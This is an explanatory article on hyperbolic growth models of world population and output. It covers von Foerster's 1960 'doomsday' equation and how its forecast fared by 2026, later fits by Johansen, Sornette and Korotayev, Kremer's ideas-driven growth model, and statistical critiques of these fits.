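# Hyperbolic and superexponential fits to long-run world population and output

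## What is hyperbolic growth, and why do people see it in world history?

Hyperbolic growth is growth that speeds up as the quantity gets larger, fast enough that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date. The name comes from the hyperbola, the curve you get by plotting 1 divided by the time left before a fixed date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026, a date they called "doomsday". Since then, physicists, economists and others have found that curves of this family fit estimates of past world population and output surprisingly closely. Nobody expects the population to become infinite, but researchers disagree about what, if anything, the close fit implies about future growth.

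### Population and output since 10,000 BCE

The fits mostly use two series, world population and gross world product (GWP). GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, and it equals population times average income. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so changes in GWP before then mostly reflect changes in population.

Roodman (2020) compiled both series in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. A few rows are enough to see the pattern.

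| Year | Population (millions) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average yearly GWP growth since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1.6 | | |
| 1 CE | 168 | 78 | 0.04% | about 1,800 years |
| 1700 | 603 | 397 | 0.1% | about 730 years |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 5,318 | 1.0% | about 67 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 73,640 | 3.8% | about 18 years |

Each figure in the last two columns is the natural logarithm of the ratio between Roodman's levels in two rows, divided by the number of years between them. The early levels are very rough. Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. The averages also smooth over long flat stretches and some declines. In the full series, GWP does not change between 200 and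 500 CE, and it falls from $198 billion to $190 billion between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death.

Still, the rate rose about a hundredfold from the first interval to the last. This was clearly not exponential growth, which has a constant rate, so that every doubling takes equally long. If GWP had kept growing at its pre-1 CE rate of 0.04% a year, it would have been about $170 billion in 2019, less than the world probably produced in 1200. Growth whose rate rises over time is called superexponential, and on these figures the growth of GWP clearly was. Hyperbolic growth is a specific kind of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate depends on the level according to a particular formula.

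### The equation

The formula is short:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is the level of population or GWP. The constant s scales the growth rate. B, the scale exponent, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, then Y^B is always 1, the growth rate is always s, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles.

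A growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the level, so in calculus the same equation reads

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

The easiest way to solve it is to follow Y^(−B) instead of Y. By the chain rule, Y^(−B) changes at the rate −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt. Put in the expression for dY/dt and all the powers of Y cancel, leaving −sB, a constant. So Y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

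Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt

Something that falls at a steady pace reaches zero sooner or later. And when Y to a negative power is zero, Y is infinite. This happens at time T = Y₀^(−B) / (sB), which is the finite-time singularity. Written in terms of T, the solution is

Y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

When B is 0, this argument fails because Y^0 stays at 1 instead of falling. The solution is then the ordinary exponential, Y = Y₀ × e^(st), which grows without limit but is finite on every date.

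Since s × Y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the time left until the singularity is 1 / (B × current growth rate). An economy that sits exactly on such a curve with B = 0.5 and is growing 1% a year has 200 years left. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a research group's analysis of a different GWP series by the economist Bradford DeLong, also gives about 200 years. AI Impacts found that doubling the size of the world economy multiplied its absolute yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which means a B of 0.5 to 0.75. The 200-year figure corresponds to B = 0.5, and B = 0.75 would give about 133 years.

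### Why infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time

Adding up the doubling times shows how hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The economy is now twice as large, so its growth rate has also doubled, and the next doubling takes 500 years. The one after that takes 250 years, then 125, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take a total of only 2,000 years.

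For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated a B of about 0.55, which implies a gentler acceleration. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so output has to rise about 3.5-fold for the growth rate to double. If the first doubling again takes 1,000 years, the next three take about 683, 467 and 319 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes roughly 3,150 years in total. With B as low as 0.1, the total is about 15,000 years. The total is finite whenever B is above 0, because each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before it. At B = 0 every doubling takes equally long, so the total grows without limit.

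Acceleration alone does not guarantee a singularity, so showing that growth has accelerated for ten thousand years does not show that it was heading for one. A double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially, speeds up forever but stays finite at every date. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, which eventually rises more slowly than any positive power of the level. If the first doubling again takes 1,000 years, the next four take 585, 415, 322 and 263 years, and the times do not shrink quickly enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period. The first thousand years contain one doubling, the second thousand two, the third four and the fourth eight, and this pattern continues without end. The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has solutions of exactly this type, as Roodman points out.

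### A rough estimate of B

The table is enough for a crude estimate of B. What follows is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a published result. Average growth went from 0.0389% a year in the first interval to 3.81% in the last, a factor of about 98. For a typical level of GWP in each interval, take the geometric mean of its two ends. That gives about $11 billion for the years before 1 CE and about $19,800 billion for the years after 1950, a factor of about 1,770. B is then the power that turns 1,770 into 98:

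B ≈ ln 98 / ln 1,770 ≈ 0.61

Using the level at the start of each interval instead of the mean gives a B of 0.57, and using the level at the end gives 0.67. So B comes out around 0.6, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated with a much more careful method.

Repeating the calculation on neighbouring intervals gives less reassuring results. B is about 0.3 from the first interval to the second, about 1.1 from the second to the third, which includes the Industrial Revolution, and about 0.5 from the third to the fourth. A single exponent therefore fits the parts rather badly, even though it fits the whole span tolerably. The variation could be noise around one trend, or growth could have jumped a few times without following a single trend.

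### Two meanings of "hyperbolic"

Some authors use "hyperbolic" only for the case B = 1, because only then is Y itself a plain hyperbola, C / (T − t). The physicist Victor Yakovenko uses it this way in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), which treats the simple hyperbola as the pattern to test. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) derives the same case from an economic model, with the population growth rate proportional to population over most of history. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tests the "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis", which it defines as the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the economy.

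Roodman objected to this definition in a comment under Garfinkel's post. He argued that what matters is whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity. Evidence against B = 1 might not count against B = 0.55, and a reader could easily mistake a rejection of B = 1 for a rejection of all positive values. He is right about the mathematics, although a B very close to 0 would put the singularity so far off that few people would care about it. The wider definition, which uses "hyperbolic" for any B above 0 and "strictly hyperbolic" for B = 1, avoids this confusion.

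Other papers give the exponent as 1/B, the power on the time remaining (T − t). Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, found that a simple hyperbola best fits world population from 1 to 1973 CE, while a "quadratic" hyperbola, C / (T − t)², best fits world output. Their quadratic curve corresponds to B = 0.5.

They report close fits. R², the share of variation a curve accounts for, was 0.9991 for population with the simple hyperbola and 0.9986 for output with the quadratic one. When they swapped the curves, R² was still 0.9963 and 0.9956. A few very large modern values make up most of the variation in these series, so almost any curve that stays low for centuries and then rises steeply will have a high R². The fits are therefore good evidence that growth accelerated, but weak evidence for one exponent over another.

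### Three ways to plot it

This idea is persuasive largely because of graphs in which twelve thousand years of history fall on roughly a straight line. Three kinds of plot are common, and they have different weaknesses.

If we plot **level against time remaining, both on logarithmic scales**, the solution above implies that a hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line with a steepness of 1/B. With B = 0.55, GWP rises about 65-fold every time the years remaining fall by a factor of ten. An exponential bends on the same axes and flattens towards the right-hand edge. Roodman's version spaces 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 equally, and GWP follows the line so closely that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it.

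Drawing this plot requires choosing a singularity date first. Roodman took 2047 from his own statistical model. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, which plotted doubling times against years before 2020, called that year an arbitrary choice. The choice affects the fitted exponent. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the population data and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 on the time remaining, equivalent to a B of 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88. He thinks the method can find an exponent but is a poor way to find the date.

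The time axis also squeezes the early millennia and stretches the recent decades. With 2047 as the end date, the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 take up nearly as much width as the first eleven thousand years of the series.

One way to look for hyperbolic growth is to plot 1/N against calendar time, where N is population or output. If growth is strictly hyperbolic, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date, so the date can be read off the axis instead of being chosen beforehand. Physicists commonly use this method for quantities that blow up near a phase transition. In Yakovenko's plot of world population, the points follow a roughly straight line from 1800 to about 2000, which would reach zero around 2030. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, used the same method on Maddison's estimates of world output and also saw a straight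 line.

But the line is straight only when B = 1. When B = 0.55, the reciprocal curves and flattens as it nears zero, and a straight line would require plotting Y^(−0.55) instead. A reciprocal plot also gives most of its vertical range to the smallest values, which here are the oldest and least certain. In Roodman's GWP figures, about 80% of the fall in 1/Y between 1 CE and 2019 happens by 1700 and little more than 1% after 1950, so a large recent departure from the trend could be almost invisible.

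Plotting **growth rate against level, both on logarithmic scales**, is the most direct test, because these are the two sides of the original equation. The slope is B. A horizontal line means exponential growth, and a rising straight line means hyperbolic growth with the slope as its exponent. The plot doesn't require choosing a date. (AI Impacts drew a similar plot with doubling time in place of the growth rate, so a hyperbola slopes downwards.) The drawback is that growth rates are noisy. Each is calculated from the difference between neighbouring estimates, so errors that hardly show in the levels can obscure it.

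Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, made this plot from 206 population figures, which they merged from several sources and smoothed. They found several distinct stretches instead of one straight line. The plot rises from 10,000 to 5500 BCE, from 1500 to 700 BCE and from about 1680 to 1966, and is roughly horizontal from 5500 to 1700 BCE, from 700 to 200 BCE and from 1100 to 1680 CE. The points follow a nearly straight line with a slope close to 1 only between about 1790 and 1966. After 1966 the growth rate fell even as population kept rising. The exact boundaries of the early stretches are unreliable because they depend heavily on the smoothing and on figures that are partly guesswork.

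## What did the first hyperbolic fits predict, and how did they fare?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started this literature with the fit in *Doomsday*, where they also argued why human populations should grow differently from those of other animals. They began with the simplest equation of population growth, in which the yearly increase is the number of people, *N*, times a rate, *a*, equal to the birth rate minus the death rate. They called *a* the "productivity" of an individual, though it is unrelated to output per worker. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential.

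In most species, crowding lowers a because animals compete for food and space. Biologists often write this as a = a₀ − a₁N. The population then follows the S-shaped logistic curve, growing quickly at first and leveling off at a₀/a₁. This works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, but von Foerster and his colleagues argued that it may not work for creatures that can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one animal's gain is another's loss. People form coalitions, and if the coalitions keep merging, the whole population becomes a single player with nature as its only opponent. A larger coalition should be more capable and better protected against hazards, so a should rise with N.

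They proposed, "tentatively", that a = a₀ × N^(1/k). This is the growth equation from the previous section, with 1/k in place of B. The argument about coalitions suggests that a rises with N, but not that it rises as a power of N, and the singularity depends on that choice. If a rose with the logarithm of N, which the argument also allows, N would grow as a double exponential, which never reaches infinity.

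### Twenty-four estimates and a date

To test the formula, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their sources included United Nations and League of Nations publications, encyclopaedias and almanacs, and they threw out any figure that seemed to have been copied from another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

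N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an error range of ±5.50 years on the date, ±0.009 on the exponent k and ±0.14 × 10¹¹ on the constant at the top. Since B is 1/k, this is a B of about 1.01, which is almost strictly hyperbolic. The typical gap between curve and data (the root mean square) was about 7%.

On this curve, the doubling time is always about half the time left. The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its formula yields 0.504. The curve implied a doubling time of roughly 33 years in 1960. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that it implied five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

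The authors wrote as if they were confident about the date. They calculated that, given the formula and the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards for fun, which gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

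For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while Roodman's figure is 168 million and others put it near 300 million. If even the lower of these had been among the 24 estimates, that miss alone would have pushed the typical gap above 7%. So the early figures behind the fit were presumably much lower than the ones researchers use today, and the close fit over two thousand years depended partly on numbers that have since changed.

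The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and Friday 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke. The error range in the paper runs from May 2021 to May 2032.

### How seriously did the authors mean it?

The paper ends with an argument for birth control. Technology had fed a growing population for over 100 generations, and the authors expected it to do so for at least three more. They therefore predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

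TIME's 1960 report on the paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, said that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, remembers it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek call to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), found the intent harder to determine, even with access to von Foerster's archive. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He once wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter that *Science* was about to print, then had to rewrite it when he learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke.

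In March 1961 *Science* published several letters from scientists, including Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) in *Doomsday*, and in June it published one from the demographer Ansley Coale. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied both times. Demographers and natural scientists mainly disagreed about what to base a population forecast on. Demographers used birth and death rates, which they tended to assume would stabilize. The natural scientists looked at total population and saw no sign of it stabilizing. They also thought demographers were leaving out people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources.

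The authors' last contribution was an April 1962 letter headed "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast says what will happen. Demographers usually call their figures projections, so anyone who treats them as forecasts bears the risk of error. The *Doomsday* paper could be defended in the same way, because its subtitle says only that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". But the text also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is a forecast by any ordinary standard.

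Another objection needs no statistics. On the fitted curve, the population growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 5.9% in 2010 and about 10% in 2017. The highest national birth rates on record are about 55 per thousand, or 5.5%. So by 2010 the world's population could not have grown that fast even if every country had matched those birth rates and nobody had died. The equation was bound to fail well before 2026, whatever people decided about family size.

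### The record to November 2026

The table below compares the formula with United Nations figures (2024 revision), in billions of people at mid-year. The last column shows a naive alternative, which assumes that population keeps growing from 1960 at 1.9% a year, the average rate for the 1950s in the same figures.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual | Actual as a share of formula | Constant 1.9% growth |
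|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 112% | 4.01 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 104% | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 88% | 6.45 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 28% | 9.43 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 6% | 10.4 |

For three decades the formula's population figures were, if anything, too low. When the mathematician James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in July 1975, the world had 12% more people than the formula predicted. By 1987, when the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", the gap had fallen to about 6%. World population reached 4 billion in 1974, six years earlier than the formula predicted, and 5 billion in 1987, more than two years earlier. Umpleby's list of the whole exchange, *Papers on World Population*, includes both notes.

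The curve overtook the population around the start of 1994, almost exactly halfway between publication and doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also puts the population above the curve at the halfway point. Some accounts put the break later, such as the lecture slides *Human Population* (2018), which have the population tracking the equation until around 1999. By then the curve was about 14% too high, but that gap is easy to miss on a graph that spans two thousand years.

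After that the gap widened fast. The curve passed 7 billion in 2000 and 8 billion in 2003, but the actual population didn't reach those levels until 2011 and 2022. On Friday 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people. The forecast is wrong even at the far end of its error range. Moving the singularity to May 2032, the latest date in that range, and keeping the other constants still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

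The formula was accurate to within about 12% for more than thirty years, on data that were not available when it was fitted. Defenders of the equation have emphasized this accuracy, but constant growth at 1.9% did better in every row of the table. (Someone using the figures available in 1960 might have chosen a slightly lower rate, which would have made the early rows a little worse and the later ones better.) The years from 1960 to 1990 therefore provide very little evidence about whether growth was hyperbolic, because a hyperbola far from its singularity and an exponential look much alike over a few decades.

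Comparing the population's level with the curve was also a slow way to detect a change. The population's growth rate fell below the curve's in the mid-1970s, but its level stayed above the curve for nearly twenty more years. In 1990 the population was growing at about 1.7% a year, compared with 2.7% for the curve. The world was still "ahead of schedule" in Umpleby's sense only because of the lead it had built up earlier.

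Cohen explained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a bit unfair to the paper, which recommended exactly that. Birth rates did fall to a little over two children per woman, though largely without anything like a peoplo-stat.

### Later fits: 2052, and a squared hyperbola for output

The best-known revival of the idea was *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001). They analysed world population from year 0 to 1998, Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, and a set of stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economy were heading for a singularity at the same time, 2052 ± 10 years.

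For population, a plain power-law fit with the date of the singularity left free gave 2078. The next fit added a wave whose cycles shorten as the singularity approaches, a pattern that physicists have reported in material failure and some other processes that build up to a sudden break. The best fit with the wave gave 2056 and the second-best 2079. This curve, which has seven adjustable constants, was then refitted to eight versions of the population series, made by dropping a few points from either end or adding one. The window of 2052 ± 10 comes from seven of the versions, which gave broadly similar results. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, did not agree with the rest.

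The ±10 is therefore a spread across heavily overlapping copies of the same data, not a standard error, and the range excludes the second-best solution of 2079. The version that differs from the others is also the closest to what a forecaster in von Foerster's day would have had.

The economic evidence is weaker still. For world output, Johansen and Sornette assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 rather than estimating one, and found that the power law described the data satisfactorily. They applied the power law to the logarithm of output, which makes the curve much more explosive than the hyperbolas in the previous section. Simple fits that estimated the date gave 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index. A more elaborate fit to the Dow gave 2053, but only after they had discarded most candidate fits, whose constants fell outside a range chosen beforehand. With this much freedom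 in the fitting, agreement on a date in the 2050s is not very surprising.

Their extrapolation of the Dow reached 36,000 to 40,000 points in 2018–2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, a few years later than they predicted.

Their most interesting contribution is to read a singularity as the sign of a coming change of regime, like the critical point at which a material changes phase, because nothing in nature becomes infinite. In real systems, friction and finite size smooth the singularity into a finite peak. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations it whirls faster without limit as it settles, but the real coin loses energy to drag and contact with the table, and stops abruptly. On this view, the slowdown in population growth, which they date from 1970, is a sign that the transition has already begun.

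This fits the facts, but it would also fit many other facts. Continued acceleration would have counted as the approach to the singularity, and deceleration 80 years early is treated as a small error. They defend the 80 years as only about 4% of the two thousand years they studied. With that much tolerance, it is hard to say what observation in 2052 would show the prediction to be wrong. The claim that growth will stop accelerating at some point is much safer than a date, and most critics of hyperbolic extrapolation would accept it.

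The physicist Sergei Kapitza modified the hyperbolic equation so that the population levels off. If the population is C / (T − t), its yearly increase is C / (T − t)², which becomes infinite at T. Kapitza added a constant, the square of a period of roughly four decades, to the denominator of the yearly increase, so that it peaks at T and then falls. Johansen and Sornette also describe his argument that historical epochs have shortened in a geometric series, so that they are about equally long on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. The modified equation describes population far more sensibly, but the data from before the slowdown barely constrain the added constant, because it hardly affects the curve until the last century or so.

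Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues still used the original hyperbola to describe past population growth. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the 1960 result a "striking discovery" and takes such fits as a sign that social evolution follows simple "macrolaws". For output, Korotayev and Malkov used the squared hyperbola mentioned earlier. This curve follows from the first if income per person rises in proportion to population, because output then rises with the square of population.

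Roodman's figures allow a quick test of this link. Between 1700 and 2019 the population grew 12.6-fold, so output should have grown about 160-fold. It grew 185-fold, which is fairly close. Between 1 CE and 1700 the population grew 3.6-fold, so output should have grown about 13-fold, but it grew only fivefold. Income per person barely moved before 1700, so the squared relation fails for most of the period despite Korotayev and Malkov's very high R².

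### Why fitting levels against time is weak evidence

All of these studies fit a smooth curve to levels of population or output over time. This method makes it hard to estimate the date and the exponent separately. Johansen and Sornette call the problem "highly degenerate", meaning that very different pairs of constants fit about equally well. The exponent in their fits therefore rose from 0.88 to 1.14 as they moved the assumed date from 2030 to 2050.

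Two data points show why. The world had 1 billion people in 1804 and 6 billion in 1999. If the singularity is in 2030, the time remaining fell from 226 years to 31, a factor of 7.3, while the population rose by a factor of 6, so the exponent is ln 6 / ln 7.3, or about 0.90. If it is in 2040, the time remaining fell by a factor of only 5.8, so the exponent must be 1.02 to produce the same population growth. For 2050, it is 1.14. The exponent rose by nearly the same amount in fits to the full data set.

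So whether world population was strictly hyperbolic depends on the assumed doomsday date, which the data do not settle. The web page *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, suggests trying a doomsday in 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 and calls the fit "reasonably nice".

The error ranges are another difficulty. Korotayev and Malkov rely on R² instead. Von Foerster and colleagues did give error ranges, but ordinary least squares gives trustworthy ones only if the gaps between curve and data are independent of each other. They made sure that their 24 estimates came from independent sources, but that doesn't make the gaps independent. If a plague or a long war leaves the population below the curve in one century, it will probably still be below the curve in the next, because the next generation starts from fewer people. Neighbouring gaps are therefore correlated, and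 the 24 estimates contain much less information than 24 independent measurements would. The true uncertainty about the date was almost certainly a good deal larger than 5.5 years.

The claim that the forecast needed only a short extrapolation was also misleading. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last observation, which is about right in calendar years, but the extrapolation in population was much larger. On their curve, population grows about 28-fold from year 1 to 1958 and another 48-fold from 1958 to the middle of 2025, with infinitely many doublings still to come before doomsday.

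The most fundamental problem is that the fitting method contradicts the theory it is supposed to support. In the theory, the growth rate depends on how many people there are. If a disaster killed a quarter of the world's population, growth would slow down, and for B = 1 the time left until the singularity would increase by a third. In 1350, with 677 years to go on the 1960 curve, such a disaster would have delayed the singularity by about 225 years. But a fit of population levels against time has one fixed singularity date, so it treats the disaster as a temporary dip, after which the population returns to the old curve. If the theory is right, every large shock in the past two thousand years permanently moved the date, and future large shocks will too.

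## Why would a larger world grow faster?

Von Foerster and his colleagues had only a loose argument about coalitions to explain why growth should speed up as population rises. Economists later found a mechanism that leads to nearly the same equation. More people produce more ideas, which everyone can use, and for most of history better ideas led to larger populations rather than higher incomes per person. Kremer combined these two claims in a model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years.

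### Ideas, people and land

A plough can work only one field at a time, but any number of farmers can use its design at once. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry. Inventing something takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a billion. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and each person can benefit from all of them. The economist Simon Kuznets made this argument in 1960.

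The argument that new ideas in turn lead to more people comes from Thomas Malthus. When farmers learn to get more food from their land, incomes rise above subsistence and the population grows until the extra people have pushed incomes back down. Open Philanthropy gives the example of new insights into growing wheat or raising sheep, which for most of history led to larger populations with little improvement in living standards.

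Kremer's model starts with output, Y, which depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land T:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Since α is less than 1, doubling the number of workers on the same land less than doubles output. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate for land's share, 1−α, which makes α two-thirds. If we measure land in units that make T equal to 1, income per person is

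Y/p = A / p^(1−α)

Now suppose that population adjusts immediately, so that income per person always equals a subsistence level ȳ. Rearranging gives the population that a given technology can support:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. (Eight times the workers on the same land produce four times the output, and the doubled technology makes it eight times.) In terms of growth rates,

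growth rate of p = growth rate of A / (1−α)

Finally, technology grows in proportion to the number of potential inventors, where g measures how inventive each person is:

growth rate of A = g × p

Putting the last two equations together gives Kremer's result:

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)] × p

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B = 1. Income per person is constant, so total output follows the same equation.

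The relevant population is everyone whose inventions can eventually spread to everyone else. The model therefore doesn't predict that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can make good use of technology invented elsewhere. Low research output in poor, crowded countries doesn't refute the model either. Poverty may well make people less inventive, but in a Malthusian economy income per person stays constant as population grows, so people needn't become less inventive.

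Kremer did not expect population to become infinite. In his full model, population takes time to respond to income. Technology eventually grows faster than population, incomes rise, and people start having fewer children.

### What if ideas get harder to find?

The equation for technology contains a strong assumption. It implies that a million people improve technology by the same percentage each year whether they start with stone axes or steam engines. Kremer also considers a more general version, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

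dA/dt = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent ψ (psi) is above 1 if larger populations make each inventor more productive, for example through specialisation, and below 1 if inventors duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects new research. If φ is 1, we get the simple model back. If it is 0, each invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, so percentage gains get harder. If it is negative, even the absolute gains shrink.

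To find B, divide by A to get the growth rate of technology, then use the fact that A is proportional to p^(1−α) in a Malthusian economy. Population growth is then proportional to p^B, where

B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−α)

Growth is hyperbolic if ψ is greater than (1−φ)(1−α). With α = 2/3, ψ = 1 and φ = 0, B is 2/3, so growth can approach a singularity even though ideas are getting harder to find.

Growth can accelerate because better technology supports a larger population, which includes more inventors. When technology doubles, the population rises eightfold, and the research needed for the next 1% improvement rises by a factor of 2^(1−φ). If ψ is 1, growth accelerates when this factor is less than eight, that is, when φ is above −2.

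Kremer's estimate was well above that. He combined B = 1 for the Malthusian past with modern technology growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1%, and got φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. But Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth.

Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on US data for 1930–2015, that corresponds to φ = −2.1. With ψ = 1 and a land share of one-third, B is 1 − 3.1/3, or about −0.03. Each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain 8.6 times as hard but supports only eight times as many people. Growth would be very slightly slower than exponential, with no singularity.

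However, this result is sensitive to its assumptions. Kremer also describes a version with capital, in which land's share could be as low as 0.1. The same φ then gives a B of 0.69, and growth is strongly hyperbolic again. It is also unclear whether a figure for modern American research applies to Bronze Age farmers. The mechanism is compatible with a B of 1, with Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for output, and with growth that is not hyperbolic.

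Garfinkel also offers a thought experiment, which he admits is a bit unfair to the theory. He imagines the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE on a much larger Earth, with as many people as there are today. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology improves, the model implies that their economy would soon be growing much faster than the modern one, which seems hard to believe. Writing, schools and laboratories presumably matter too, but the model can include them only as unexplained changes in g.

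### Growth against population since one million BCE

Kremer tested the model on 37 intervals between 1,000,000 BCE and 1990. For each interval, he compared the average population growth rate with the population at the start. Because each comparison starts from the actual population, the test allows plagues and other shocks to have lasting effects, unlike a fit of population against time.

He found that each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as strictly hyperbolic growth requires, and R² was 0.92. The estimate was 0.54 using only the intervals after 200 BCE, and between 0.50 and 0.82 using three other population series.

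Eight of the 37 intervals begin in 1900 or later, when both population and growth were far higher than before, so these points largely determine the unweighted line. Kremer therefore also gave longer intervals more weight, reasoning that random shocks average out over time. The slope hardly changed, at 0.50, but R² fell to 0.62.

These regressions assume that B is 1. Kremer then let the data choose the exponent, with these printed results:

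| Longer intervals get more weight? | Start of last interval | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1980 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Yes | 1960 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| No | 1980 | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| No | 1960 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Roodman quotes an exponent of 1.22, from an estimate that excludes the 1970s and 1980s. Including those decades lowers the exponent to 1.03, because population growth had slowed by then.

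The unweighted results move in the opposite direction, which makes little sense. The paper appears to have printed these two estimates in the wrong columns. An exponent of 1.43, with the constants printed beside it, implies growth of well over 3% a year in the 1980s, but the rate in Kremer's data is 1.8%. A least-squares fit that included the 1980s would not miss them so badly. The same curve fits the data up to 1960 well, with an R² of about 0.95 by a rough recalculation, which matches the paper's figure for the shorter sample. If the two estimates were swapped, leaving out the slow decades raises B under either weighting.

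The estimates run from 0.9 to 1.4, a much wider range than you would expect from the standard errors. Kremer himself advises treating them with skepticism.

More seriously, B can be positive even if growth didn't accelerate steadily. Garfinkel points out that if growth had been zero until 1700 and a constant 2% afterwards, this kind of regression would still find a B significantly above 0. To test Kremer's explanation, we need to know whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

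Garfinkel ran the regression on data starting in 10,000 BCE and added later observations one at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above 0 for most of the period, but mainly because of a single observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that observation, the result again appeared only from roughly the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's weighted regression finds a significant effect at every date after 4000 BCE, but his sample also includes hundreds of thousands of years of very slow growth among hunter-gatherers.

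Kremer replies to this kind of doubt with averages over very long periods. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until 1 CE, and by 0.073% from 1 CE to 1600, so growth sped up before industrialisation. But the typical population (the geometric mean of the start and end) was about twelve times as large in the last period as in the one before it, while growth only doubled. That implies a B of about 0.27, far below 1. The same calculation for the two earlier periods gives about 1.5, because growth rose so much after farming began.

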